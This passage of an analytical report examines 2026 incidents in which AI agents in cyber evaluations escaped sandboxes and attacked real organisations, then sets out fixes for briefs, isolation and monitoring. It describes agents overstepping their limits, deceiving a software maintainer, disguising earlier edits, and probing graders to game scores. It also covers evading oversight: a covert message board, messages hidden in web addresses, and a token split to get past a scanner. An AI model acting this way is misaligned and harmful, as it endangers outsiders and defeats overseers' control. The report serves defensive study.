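The replays also make the research model's decision to stop look more like luck than a sign that more advanced models behave better, as it had seemed to Anthropic in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping by action 120. It might instead have settled into a course and never stopped, and Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

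Opus 4.7 fits the July explanation worst, because it did not think its target was simulated. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. That 100% rate probably overstates its ability to recognise the problem, because a pointed question can push a model towards the answer the questioner seems to want. The model could apparently work out the right answer when asked, but nothing in the task prompted it to, and it raised ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays.

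These experiments have three weaknesses. A replay starts from a record that already contains hours of the model's own work, some of it harmful, and the model may just continue what it was doing. Other AI models did much of the grading. None of the replays Anthropic describes starts a run from the beginning with a true statement about the network, which would be the most direct test of the July explanation.

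Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this seems right. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real companies, but not why they acted as they did once there. A tester who fixed only the network would be relying on never making a similar mistake again.

### What the training had taught

How the models learned may be part of that explanation. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" during training is usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. In one, it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. These episodes were concentrated in a group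 of tasks on simulated websites and applications, and some of these tasks could not be solved because the environment was flawed. A model that learns in such settings could well use the same excuse where it is false. Anthropic has not established that this happened, and the behaviour became rarer during training.

Anthropic also now regrets which of two trained versions of Mythos 5 it released. One version had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic released the version without this practice, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. A later experiment suggests that the practice reduces biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8,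 compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Anthropic's newer models do better, though unevenly. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at the critical moments of the three main incidents, the model declined to take the next step in roughly 75% to 85% of replays. Claude Opus 5 always declined when placed in Mythos 5's position, but almost never when placed in the research model's. Safety training can clearly be improved for these situations, but testers can't yet assume that a model that behaves well in one will behave well in another.

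### Open internet access at AISI

AISI's incident, also in July 2026, lacked the feature that Anthropic's first explanation depended on. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and Mythos 5 still targeted outsiders.

OpenAI's brief set more limits than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, it told the agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. But it did not explain what the agents were allowed to do with the internet connection. The test compared an existing cyber range with a new and harder one, and Schneier (2026) notes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the prompt for the harder range sometimes contained the existing range's instructions by mistake. This made the task look impossible within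 the rules.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also tried to deceive other people into running harmful code and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

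The faulty prompts do not fully explain this behaviour, since some agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions. AISI was also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, a doubt that the software developer Simon Willison quotes from its technical report.

AISI's counts are enough to estimate a rate for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

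| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The totals match the passages of the technical report that Willison quotes and Schneier summarises. Schneier adds that seven of the actions came from one Mythos 5 run, which leaves ten for the other eight runs. Counting actions therefore makes the behaviour look more widespread than counting runs does.

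The runs were not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of separate runs would. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the standard 95% intervals, which assume independence and put Mythos 5's underlying rate between about 11% and 35% and GPT-5.6 Sol's between about 0.5% and 14.5%. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without that agent, Sol might have had one unsanctioned action or none. The faulty prompts also gave several runs a shared reason to go wrong.

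AISI's rate of one run in 12 is not comparable with the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's first review. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins at real organisations, across a large collection of runs in which a model could have had internet access. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, in a single exercise where every agent was online.

AISI had relied on the models' training to set the limits that its brief left out, although it had some warning that this might not work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes cheated in its cyber tests, a finding published four days before the first unsanctioned action. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of tests. In AISI's defence, cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a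 stranger, and AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people.

Both incidents need outside review. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review but was still settling the scope when it published its first report. Until METR reports, the analysis of each incident comes from the organisation that ran the test. In October 2026, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted the supply-chain attack. The title is firmer than the "mixed picture" described in the first report.

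### The same temptation in a simulation

AISI has since tested for this behaviour without putting real people at risk. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

This is the reverse of what OpenAI found in its own conduct test, where Sol often went beyond the authorised target and Astra never did. OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable independent results, although the system card includes them.

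Both results could be correct. If AISI counted only completed attacks, its comparison would reflect skill as well as willingness. If two equally willing models each attempted an attack in 20% of runs, but one succeeded nearly every time and the other only half the time, their rates would be close to 20% and 10%. Astra is a much stronger hacker than Sol, so some of the gap could come from skill. OpenAI's result may also be narrower than it sounds. A model can learn to leave a tempting server alone and still be willing to deceive a software maintainer, particularly if its training focused on the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face.

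Clear limits in a brief do not always keep a model within scope. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Astra still went out of scope in a minority of AISI's cases when the task made the scope explicit.

### What a better brief can do

Anthropic's replays show that the right wording can make a large difference. The table lists the changes most relevant to a brief.

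| Model | Change to the text | Behaviour in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real website in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | Stopped in 0% |
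| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the scope just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Added a permitted way to abandon the task | Gave up in 100%, within four turns of losing its target |

Evidence that the company was real did not deter Opus 4.7, but a clear prohibition stopped it completely. This suggests that limits should not depend on the model's judgment of what is real. A brief for the bakery exercise could list the addresses of the permitted machines and add that the model must leave every other system alone, whether it seems real or simulated. That limit would apply even if the model was wrong about the internet. It would also have remained correct despite the misconfiguration, when neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. The statement that there was no internet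 instead gave the models a reason to dismiss what they saw.

When agents have internet access, the brief needs to list permitted targets and also rule out kinds of action, such as contacting people, creating accounts, publishing code and using credentials that belong to someone outside the exercise. AISI's brief named the networks in scope, but an agent might not treat writing to a software maintainer as attacking a system. The brief should also state what the internet connection is for, since AISI's agents needed it to download tools.

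In Mythos 5's results, a reminder that stopped the model 90% of the time was less than half as effective after three turns of the model's own activity. The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a brief that appears only at the start could be too far back to influence the model by the time it finds a way out. The harness can easily repeat the limits before each action. But even a fresh reminder failed in one replay in ten, so a tester should not rely on a well-written brief to make open internet access safe.

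Several of these runs went wrong after the intended task became impossible, or seemed to. The research model's target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command to do so failed. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also went exploring and broke into a third party's machine. A tester could have prevented this incident more easily than any of the others.

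The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A model that is allowed to give up might abandon a task that was hard but solvable, and its score would then understate its ability. Anthropic's wording limits this risk by letting the model end the task without penalty only if it believed that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason. The tester can read the reason, fix whatever was broken and run the task again. Listing the permitted targets should distort the score less, because a correctly built task can be solved within its limits. The list makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a criminal would not follow it, but routes through real third parties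 should not count towards the score.

Before starting a run, a tester can check the brief against this list:

- **The network:** The brief states truthfully what the machines can reach, and someone has tested the connection instead of relying on the design.
- **Targets:** The brief lists every permitted target by address and puts everything else off limits, real or simulated. No fictional company shares its name with a real one.
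- **Forbidden actions:** The brief rules out contacting people, creating outside accounts, publishing code, using outsiders' credentials and working with agents from other runs. The harness repeats these limits as the run goes on.
- **A solvable task:** Someone has solved the task within the rules, using the exact prompt that the model will get, and the target will stay available for the whole run.
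- **A way to give up:** The brief explains how to end a broken task and promises no penalty for doing so. The tester has tried the command and knows that it works.

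## Isolating a model that runs without deployment safeguards

A model's instructions can contain mistakes, and the model can ignore them even when they are correct. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, had clear instructions to use one specified flaw in one target, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face instead. The runs had no classifiers and no reviewer of actions, so the sandbox was the main safeguard left to stop the agents.

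When OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, 2026, it described this sandbox as "highly isolated". The agents' machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they got online through a shared service that had one.

### What a sandbox has to block

Suppose a tester wants a model to break into the imaginary bakery's website. The model's commands run on one computer, the website runs on another, and nothing that happens on either should affect anyone else. The sandbox has to block direct internet access, indirect access through shared services, contact between separate runs, and access to the machine that hosts the sandbox.

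Direct internet access is the easiest kind to block and to check. A firewall blocks every outside connection, and the tester attempts a few to confirm that they fail. Anthropic's incidents began when a misconfiguration left the machines online.

Indirect internet access is harder to spot. Hacking tasks often require extra software, so a tester may provide an internal server that stores software packages. If a model requests a package that the server doesn't have, the server downloads it from the internet. A flaw in the server could let the model choose what the server downloads and so read any website, even though a check of the model's own computer would find no direct internet connection.

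Agents in separate runs can also communicate through the package server. If the tester runs the bakery task 1,000 times, each run should be an independent attempt. But if every agent can create folders on the server, one agent can write a message in a folder's name and the other 999 can read it. The results are then no longer independent, and an agent that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

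Reaching the host means escaping the sandbox into the machine that runs it. Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs apart but let them share one operating system. A flaw in that system's core can let a program take over the whole machine and read any passwords stored there. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker who takes over that system still needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

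### A benchmark with tasks that may be impossible

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turned 898 real software flaws into tasks. OpenAI's July runs used this original set, which is slightly larger than the current one. Each task includes an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent must develop that input into a full attack.

In the published benchmark, an AI judge checks the record of each run to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. This check removed many apparent successes in the original tests, which ran with the developers' safeguards off. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw.

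Usually, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the intended one. In a few cases, it decided that the intended flaw could not be exploited and looked for something else to attack. Wang and colleagues rightly regard this as an important sign of capability. In hindsight, it was also a warning about isolation, because a stuck agent can also attack the sandbox.

Some tasks probably have no legitimate solution. A flaw that crashes a program doesn't always let an attacker take control of it, and the benchmark does not include a working exploit for every task. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so a model could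 have been credited with solving an impossible task if it got the flag another way.

### A weak point that agents had already found

OpenAI's package server ran Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. Many research runs used the same credentials for it. According to METR, Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, and the minimum permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages.

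Agents discovered this well before the July tests, while working on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive links that it could not open. It tried and failed to get online through the package service, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. The shared credentials already allowed this, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw.

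By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them make the service send requests to websites of their choice. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service through a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed login credentials. They kept that access until July 4, when their heavy use crashed the service.

OpenAI rebuilt the service over the next two days. It removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI describes this as a side effect, since the leaders handling the outage did not know how important the board was.

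Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service. Later that day, agents restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names, which they could do without logging in.

The repair closed the routes OpenAI knew about but kept the arrangement that had made them possible. Separate runs still shared one service that could reach the internet. An agent needed only one more flaw to open another route, and these agents were good at finding flaws. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, and wiping the server could not remove anything the model had learned from them.

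### The attack on Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. That model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

On July 9, two agents independently took control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt as intended, but the agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

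Agents also took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. They used it as a relay to reach other systems. On July 10, an agent found the 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset.

The main compromise began early on July 11, when an agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to make a server disclose its credentials. That afternoon, agents used another flaw to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they then went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users and had downloaded four private code repositories.

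The attack slowed partly through luck. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until July 20.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board, but the small minority that did was enough to breach Hugging Face's systems. One agent found the credentials and the first flaw in those systems, another was the first to run commands there, and hundreds more copied and extended their work.

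The board also gave agents a reason to take risks that a single agent would have avoided. Some tried to crash their own targets so that others could learn from the result, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

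On July 19, after the original runs had ended, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to become administrators again. That day, agents also used a publicly known Linux flaw to get from the package service's container into the machine hosting it. From there, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Besides separating runs that happen at the same time, sandboxes therefore need to wipe any storage that a later run could read.

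### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% refers to distinct tasks, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

This is strong evidence that impossible or very hard tasks contributed to the incident. However, the agents' unusually long reasoning may explain part of the effect, since an agent stuck on a task works on it for longer. The published tests of ExploitGym normally gave each attempt two hours, while many of OpenAI's agents ran for days. There was good reason to allow more time because Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours when Wang and colleagues extended its limit to six.

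OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks, but that would have made the benchmark less useful. Some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and a test of dangerous capabilities should be able to show when a new model does something no earlier model could. Letting agents declare a task impossible would preserve more of what the benchmark measures. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, and it is now training models to stop safely when a task seems broken.

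Training had also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and give it a particular "updated" time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, and earned a reward by using them to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library and earned a reward by breaking into the place where the original was stored and copying it.

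OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Agents also became more likely to share data through unauthorised channels. OpenAI thinks this behaviour spread from exercises in which it deliberately taught agents to work together using an approved tool.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is retrospective. OpenAI has shown that the behaviour grew during training and later appeared in the tests. To show that training caused the attack, it would need to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it still tried to escape. The possibility still matters for how developers isolate training runs. A model can escape a leaky sandbox during a capability test or during training, but in training it can also learn to look for leaks.

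### Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds

Anthropic's models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often wrote that they were doing something unintended, according to METR's check of between 10 and 30 records. METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

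Pressure from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent took the post as authorisation.

One agent decided that a plan to upload harmful datasets was malicious and avoided it. OpenAI quotes others that left the board after calling the attack unethical. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent apparently dropped the idea.

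Refusals were rare, though. METR counted 533 agents on the board as the attack gathered pace, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Even if 90% had refused, about 50 agents would have remained, with access to the same credentials and instructions. Trained restraint has to be extremely reliable to protect outsiders from a group this large, so a tester shouldn't count on it to compensate for a weak sandbox.

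### Answers or the scorer?

In July, OpenAI said the attack was an attempt to steal test solutions by models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR and Redwood Research instead think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.

Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had learned to work out the flag for any task from the benchmark's public code. The ExploitGym paper had led them to believe, mistakenly, that the grader would also check their method. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the judge described in the paper, and hoped to learn how it worked from material on Hugging Face.

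METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail. The motives also overlap, since a record of a successful attempt could contain both a solution and clues about how the scorer had graded it.

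METR's account is probably closer to the truth, because it explains why agents that already had the right flag kept attacking. By August, OpenAI had moved closer to that account. It still called looking up solutions a primary cause of the incident, but added that many agents had continued because of what they believed about the grader.

If agents were looking only for answers, keeping solutions off the internet would remove most of their reason to cheat. But it would have done little about agents that already had the answers and were looking for ways to pass them off as legitimate. OpenAI could have made the flags harder to work out by generating them from a private value instead of the benchmark's public default, but agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to cheat. A tester can't anticipate every such reason, so the sandbox has to contain the agents regardless of what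 they are looking for.

### Which repairs would have broken the chain

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off its research sandboxes' outbound network access. It then removed the package service from the sandboxes. The longer-term plan it published in August includes the repairs below.

| Repair | What it would have interrupted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or isolating the shared package service | The message board and the main route to the internet | Other services that several runs share |
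| Two independent network layers | Outside connections from a compromised service | Misuse of approved websites, or a weakness common to both layers |
| Virtual-machine isolation | The move from the package service to its host on July 19 | Network routes, and flaws in the virtual-machine software |
| Continuous attack testing | The use of unknown flaws, if testers found them first | Flaws that the testers' models cannot find |

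Removing the package service would have done the most to prevent the attack, since both the board and the main way out depended on it. Agents still need software, but a tester can install it in advance or give each run its own read-only copy of the packages. Some tests would be less convenient, and an agent might fail a task because it lacked a tool nobody had thought to include. The tester could then add the tool and rerun the task, which is a much smaller problem than another escape.

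OpenAI has not eliminated all shared services, since some workflows still need one that provides cached copies of internet content. Agents had also misused an earlier version of this service on May 26, during a different research run, when they used it to write files to Hugging Face and set up a relay there.

The new rules bar high-risk runs from direct or indirect internet access and let them use only the cached service. Other runs need case-by-case approval to get live pages through that service. Unlike a page saved in advance, a live request can carry a message out of the sandbox. It sends out at least the web address, and OpenAI has seen agents hide messages in web addresses.

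### Two network layers

In July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from connecting to the internet directly but did not stop the package service from connecting on the agent's behalf. OpenAI already had controls around each sandbox and is now adding controls around the whole cluster. These outer controls would have blocked the agent's route through the package service if they had limited that service to a short list of approved sites, but an agent might still have misused an approved site. The July agents stored stolen data in public Hugging Face datasets and in someone's account on another storage platform, so even a site with an ordinary research purpose can be used to store stolen data.

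Two layers of isolation are much better than one only if they fail independently. If the same credentials can change both layers, an attacker needs to steal only one set. On July 19, agents with stolen administrator credentials created new network entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says its new controls prevent runs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

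Contact between runs can also undo much of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose a tester launches 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking any given layer. With one layer, the chance that at least one agent escapes is about 86%. With two independent layers and no contact, a single agent has to break both, and the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000. But if the agent that breaks the inner layer can tell all the others how to do it, thousands of agents can try to break the outer one, and the chance of an escape rises to about 75%. These numbers are invented, and real agents might not share the method in time, but the example shows why a tester who adds a second layer should also close the message board.

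### Virtual machines and attack testing

Virtual-machine isolation would have had the least effect on the Hugging Face attack. The agents that took control of their virtual machines on July 9 still had to go through the package service to get online. Strengthening the isolation of an agent's computer does not help if the agent can still reach a service outside it.

This repair is more relevant to what happened on July 19, when agents broke out of the package service's own container. OpenAI plans to isolate both the code that a model writes and the software that it could compromise through its output. That is sensible because a server that handles a hostile agent's requests can be attacked even if the agent never runs a program on it.

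OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously. It had tested the old sandbox before the incident, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. Models can probably do better than those tests. The July agents found several unknown flaws in the package service within weeks, so similar models told to look for flaws might have found some of them first. Continuous testing would also catch mistakes that engineers introduce after an environment is approved.

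The newest model needs the strongest sandbox, but testing the sandbox with an older model reveals only the weaknesses that the older model can exploit. Using the new model gives a better test, but testers must then run it before they know whether the sandbox will hold. They can reduce this risk by first letting the new model attack a copy of the environment on machines with no outside connection. Even if it fails to escape in 1,000 attempts, it could still escape in the next 20,000, particularly if the real runs last longer.

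### Cutting the connection entirely

If indirect routes are hard to close, a tester could disconnect the machines from the network. This is the strongest option for a benchmark like ExploitGym, whose tasks Wang and colleagues packaged in self-contained environments. An agent can't escape through an unknown flaw in a package server if it has no package server and its machine has no outside connection.

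Disconnecting the sandbox can be impractical, because some tests need live websites and separate hardware for tens of thousands of runs could be expensive. The disconnection also can't be complete, because the model normally runs on different machines from the sandbox, and something has to carry its commands in and the results back. The July agents learned to tamper with that channel too, although METR saw them do so only to falsify results, not to escape. A tester should therefore keep the channel as simple as possible and treat everything that comes back through it as untrusted.

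OpenAI says that even if an attacker takes control of a whole cluster, there should be "minimal, if any, paths outward". In August, this was a design goal, as OpenAI was still introducing some of the controls and developing others. It published no results from attacks on the finished design, and METR's investigation did not cover the repairs.

A tester should also limit what an escaped agent would find, until the sandbox has withstood such attacks by a model at least as capable as the one inside it. The agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19 read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Machines that run code from a hacking model shouldn't have access to secrets like these.

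## Monitoring the run and stopping it

OpenAI's agents got online from their sandbox on July 8, 2026, but the company did not begin stopping their runs until July 19. Monitoring should shorten such delays by alerting testers when a sandbox fails, but an alert helps only if it reaches someone able and willing to stop the run.

### What a tester can watch

Network traffic is probably the easiest thing to watch. If a sandbox should be offline, any outside connection signals trouble, and the tester can notice it without understanding what the model is doing. A check like this would have caught Anthropic's incidents early. It works less well when the test allows internet access, because most of the traffic then looks normal. AISI received its alert because one agent was sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on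 GitHub, where it was trying to plant malicious code. Without those restrictions, the agent might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Testers can also monitor the machines themselves for new accounts, changed permissions and programs that shouldn't be running. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came from this kind of monitoring, after its security tool noticed unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package service. Such signs show that something is wrong but often not what caused it. OpenAI is now adding more sensors to its machines, along with tripwires, which are decoys that a program working as intended would not touch.

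A monitor can also read the commands the model runs and the requests it sends. Checking these actions one at a time misses a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use an access token after a scanner had blocked it. The model split the token into two pieces and joined them again later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Claude Mythos 5's attack through the PyPI software repository also included many steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic reports that the model needed an email account, tried to get a phone number to open one, and then tried to find money to pay for the number. A monitor that read the whole sequence could have flagged that a model in an offline exercise was trying to get a phone number.

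The model's written reasoning often shows what its actions are for. OpenAI has found that monitors limited to actions and final outputs perform far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. The July agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, so a monitor reading their chain of thought would have had many such statements to flag.

The monitor that OpenAI introduced after the attack combines several of these sources. Activation classifiers run at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to other models, which read the reasoning and tool calls. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, investigative agents can then examine the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

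OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a tester with enough computing power for 1,200 unmonitored runs could do about 1,000 monitored ones.

### Reviewing a run and stopping it

A review after the run can be slow and thorough. Anthropic searched its finished runs and identified its first three incidents within two days. Such a review can reveal a broken task or a leak in the sandbox before the next test, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the run. Mythos 5's malicious package did its damage in the hour or so before PyPI's security system removed it.

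A live monitor reads the run while it is in progress, but not every live monitor can stop it. Some only send an alert. The one OpenAI built for its long-running internal model can also pause the session while the user reviews what happened. Others block an action before the computer carries it out, as Anthropic's new escape classifier does. Blocking gives the most protection, but it requires a quick decision, often based on a single action. A slower monitor can evaluate the whole sequence of actions, but the model keeps running in the meantime.

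None of the organisations had live monitoring built for the tests that went wrong. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now building a system to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Anthropic concedes that watching its evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### How long detection took

The table compares the alarms in the summer's incidents with two others at OpenAI: an alert in June that did not stop the run, and an escape during training in September. For the outside attacks, the delay starts at the first known unsanctioned action against someone else. For the other two, it starts at the takeover of OpenAI's package service and at the model's first contact with the internet.

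| Incident | What raised the alarm | Who noticed | Delay before the alarm | Time from alarm to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | A scan of the internal network | Security tool and on-call staff | At most about 28 hours | Staff let the run continue |
| OpenAI, July | Unusual activity by the package service's accounts | Security tool; Hugging Face had already found the breach | About 10 days | About 5.5 hours until OpenAI began stopping runs |
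| AISI, July | Data leaving through Tor | Security team | Up to about 3 days | Within an hour |
| Anthropic, April onwards | A review of old transcripts | Anthropic's reviewers | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Runs already over; all cyber tests stopped the same day |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reaching the internet | Purpose-built monitor | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

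The ten-day delay in OpenAI's July incident is measured from July 9, when agents first ran code in a Modal customer's application. It would be nearly eight weeks if measured from May 26, when agents in an unrelated run used strangers' credentials to write files to Hugging Face.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not compare evidence until July 20, when they found that they were probably investigating the same attack.

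Stopping the runs promptly after the alert on July 19 could also have prevented some of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud. They broke out of the package service's container at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

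AISI responded much better than OpenAI to a similarly general alarm. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real project. AISI then ended every run, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Its job was easier because it had 122 runs, compared with OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents, but it also acted before it fully understood what had happened.

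### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents were getting online without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

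Port sweeps are normal in a hacking exercise, which may be why the alert seemed less urgent. But the responders had already learned that the activity went well beyond the exercise. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service the evening before, and the first confirmed case of them running their own code on it was on June 29. Stopping the run on June 27 would not have prevented the takeover, but it would have prevented most of what the agents did with that control.

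When the package service failed on July 4, investigators found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken control. But the leaders missed the importance of the message board, which the June responders had identified eight days before the investigation began.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in an article the same day that they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer. By the end of June, some people at OpenAI knew roughly what the agents were doing, so a more sensitive alarm would not have solved the problem by itself. The company also needed a rule for when those people should stop a run and whom they should tell.

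### Where the monitors were running

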